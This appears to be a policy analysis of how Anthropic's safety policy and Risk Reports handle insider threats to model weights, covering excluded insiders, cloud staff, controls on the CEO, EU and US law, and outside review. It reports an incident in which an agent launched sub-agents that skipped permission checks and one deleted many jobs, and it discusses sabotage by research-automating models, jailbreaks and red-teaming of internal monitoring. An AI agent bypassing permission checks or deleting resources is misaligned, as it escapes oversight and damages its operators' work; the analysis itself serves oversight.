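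- The weapons risk that concerned it involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, is more likely to cause this than a theft.
- Relatively few employees could steal a model, so they do not significantly affect the risk.
- The main danger from models that automate research is that they might sabotage work inside the company, which generally requires no stolen weights.

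The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable if a thief keeps the copy private. But a thief could publish the weights or sell them to someone who would. Anyone with enough computing power could then use the model. The developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it can't recall published weights.

One malicious employee is enough to steal the weights, so the small number of employees left out is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that 300 of a company's 5,000 staff can request access to the weights. The ASL-3 standard would cover the other 4,700 but not these 300. If one employee in a thousand is malicious, and access is unrelated to malice, the chance that the 300 include at least one malicious person is about 26%. Anthropic's point about sabotage is stronger, but it explains only why weight theft matters less to that danger.

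In 2025 Anthropic argued that it did not need protection against these people. Nine months later, in February 2026, it kept the exclusion in its first Risk Report under the rewritten policy, but said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations could be true, but the second means that Anthropic would still lack the defences if it decided that it needed them.

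The same Risk Report describes the excluded group in two ways. One appendix mentions insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights, while a footnote in another appendix adds anyone who can request temporary access. This matters because Anthropic has been replacing persistent access with temporary grants. That change would shrink the excluded group under the narrower wording, but under the broader wording the group might still include much of the technical staff.

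According to the security blogger's summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic kept the exclusion again in August and added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar. Outsiders can't easily test the claim about its competitors, but it is plausible, and it is a good reason not to assume that a rival can stop sophisticated insiders just because it doesn't mention them.

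### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

The dispute over cloud providers' staff, which took place on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, also centres on the 2025 footnote. After Jason Clinton of Anthropic pointed to the May update, the critic who wrote the post inferred that the company must be counting the providers' executives as sophisticated insiders.

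Anthropic rents computing from companies that also compete with it, so the head of a rival AI developer might count as an authorised insider merely because Claude runs on his company's machines. Leaving him outside the security standard would mean that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop him from downloading the weights and studying how the model works, but it wouldn't permit him to do so or imply that Anthropic would see no security incident if he did. Copying the weights could still be theft and a breach of contract.

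The text of Anthropic's 2025 policy is also evidence against the author's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and a supplier's staff are not Anthropic's internal employees. A separate clause requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in "a third-party partner's environment". The standard also covers corporate espionage, which would seem to include a provider ordering its staff to copy a customer's weights.

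Anthropic has promised strong protection against a cloud provider's staff if they count as third parties, but none if they count as sophisticated insiders. The distinction affects several large workforces, because Anthropic offers its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Clinton's short reply didn't settle which category applies, but Anthropic could do so with one sentence in the next version of the policy.

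### Controls that bind the chief executive

Anthropic's recommendations for the future cover the people its current standard leaves out, but these recommendations apply only once AI has largely automated AI research. Anthropic would consider this point reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons probably related to automation.

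Every frontier developer should then be able to make "a strong argument" that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" would not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore recommends controls on internal use that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and are meant to stop people from misusing powerful models inside the company or secretly modifying them. A separate recommendation on the theft of weights calls for security roughly in line with SL4.

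A company vets people to find out whether they will serve its interests, but its chief executive has a large say in what those interests are, and nobody more senior can supervise him day to day. Staff who are personally loyal to an executive may also make it easier for him to commit misconduct.

Automation removes another safeguard. Today, a chief executive who wanted to use a powerful model for a private scheme would need engineers to adapt it, run it and keep quiet. Any of them could refuse or report him. If AI systems can do the engineers' work, he no longer needs their cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a similar argument about seizures of political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Controls on the chief executive don't require anybody to decide whether he is trustworthy, which matters because he would probably have to approve any inquiry into that question.

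#### Why Anthropic does not commit to this alone

Anthropic does not commit to its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally" because it sees a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that stops to build strong protections falls behind and the least careful developers set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing development, but it seems weaker for controls on a company's own executives, which reduce the danger from that company's models even if no competitor adopts them. These controls would still slow some work, and SL4 security could slow a great deal of it.

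Anthropic accepts the recommendations in two situations. If it is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate research, it promises to require a strong argument "along the lines of" those recommendations, and to delay development if necessary. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this kind of argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall safety. A close race against careless competitors meets neither condition, yet that is when an executive would feel the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic would also decide for itself which situation it was in, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

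The chief executive would also help decide whether such controls on him were good enough. Under the July policy, he and the officer in charge of the policy make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its own risks with those that other developers already impose. A more convincing arrangement would give the power to change the controls to people he cannot dismiss.

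Current practice falls short of the recommendation. In February, Anthropic reported that its monitor for AI coding agents covered more than 90% of employees, and that some had opted out, for example because they handled private user data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident outside that coverage. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff noticed only because the jobs were missing.

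Nobody has suggested that the employee meant harm. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its automated review still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, and a company can't show that its rules bind the chief executive if some ordinary employees can work outside them.

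### The people whom companies still have to trust

Some people have unusual power over any set of controls. Administrators can grant permissions and change settings on the systems that hold weights, so the ASL-3 exclusion applies to nearly all of them. Security staff may have no access to the weights, which would make them "basic" insiders, yet some can decide which alerts deserve attention. Executives may have no technical access either, but they can approve an exception or pressure someone who objects. Anthropic's definition therefore covers only the ability to reach certain systems, not the ability to make other people ignore a problem.

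People under state coercion are the hardest to classify. A junior employee with no access to the model weights might let a visitor into a building because a foreign intelligence service has threatened her brother. She has only a basic insider's access, but the 2025 policy excludes her because the threat makes her state-compromised. Limiting her access would reduce what the service could force her to do, whether or not the company had promised to stop her. But a developer can do little about the threat itself, which is a government's responsibility.

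### What the law requires

#### The European Union

European rules are the most specific about insiders. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories must set a security goal that covers "insider threats". They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or the systems that control access to them. They must also restrict that access to authorised people and software, and review the permissions at least every six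 months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign but is still subject to the Act.

The code combines vetting with limits on access, and the vetting is aimed at mostly the same people whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out. A signatory that runs the checks and restricts access may still be unable to stop these people. The Commission's AI Office will have to decide whether a company can exclude them from its security goal and still claim to protect against insider threats.

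#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". It must also cover catastrophic risks from using models internally. But the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer could state that its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders and still comply, as long as it followed its published framework.

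The duty to follow the framework gives a voluntary promise some legal force, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. However, Anthropic says that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

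Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights or their theft is a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or injury. If an insider stole a model, the company would have no duty under that heading to tell the state until someone was hurt. The European code, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives signatories five days to make a first report.

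Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. These audits could be the first regular outside checks that a company cannot decline. Their value for insider risk will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will have no reason to look at insiders whom the framework leaves out.

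#### Federal law

No general federal law requires American AI companies to protect their weights against insiders. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls that would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing them. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to develop security requirements for companies that supply it with AI. These requirements would apply to developers only through their military contracts.

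Trade secret law encourages companies to protect their secrets but doesn't require them to. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so a developer that doesn't restrict who can copy its model weights may have trouble suing someone who takes them. Courts apply this test after a loss, and the measures they accept as reasonable may be much weaker than those needed to stop a spy.

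### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read a company's framework, compare it with the previous version and see which insiders it excludes. Readers caught the change in Anthropic's footnote this way. Checking whether the controls work is much harder, and GovAI notes that even Anthropic's new Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for plans to include independent tests by expert red teams, but only required the company to share the findings with management.

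Outside reviewers have seen more of Anthropic's work on misbehaving models than of its defences against staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined part of the August report for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Earlier in the year, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. That was a much stronger check because it didn't depend on the company's own description.

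Anthropic promises a fuller external review when a report covers a model that can automate research and the report's redactions would prevent an outside reader from judging the risk. The reviewers would see almost everything, could have no financial interest in the company, and could publish their disagreements. Before that point, the trust can request such a review, but the policy doesn't require one. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to show the fully unredacted report to only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. This makes a leak less likely, but fewer employees can now notice if a claim about security is wrong.

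Companies could disclose more without helping a thief. They could publish how many people can request access to their weights, how many of these work for suppliers, and whether any executive acting alone can override the rules. An auditor could then check a sample of access requests to confirm that someone independent had approved each one, including any from the chief executive's office.
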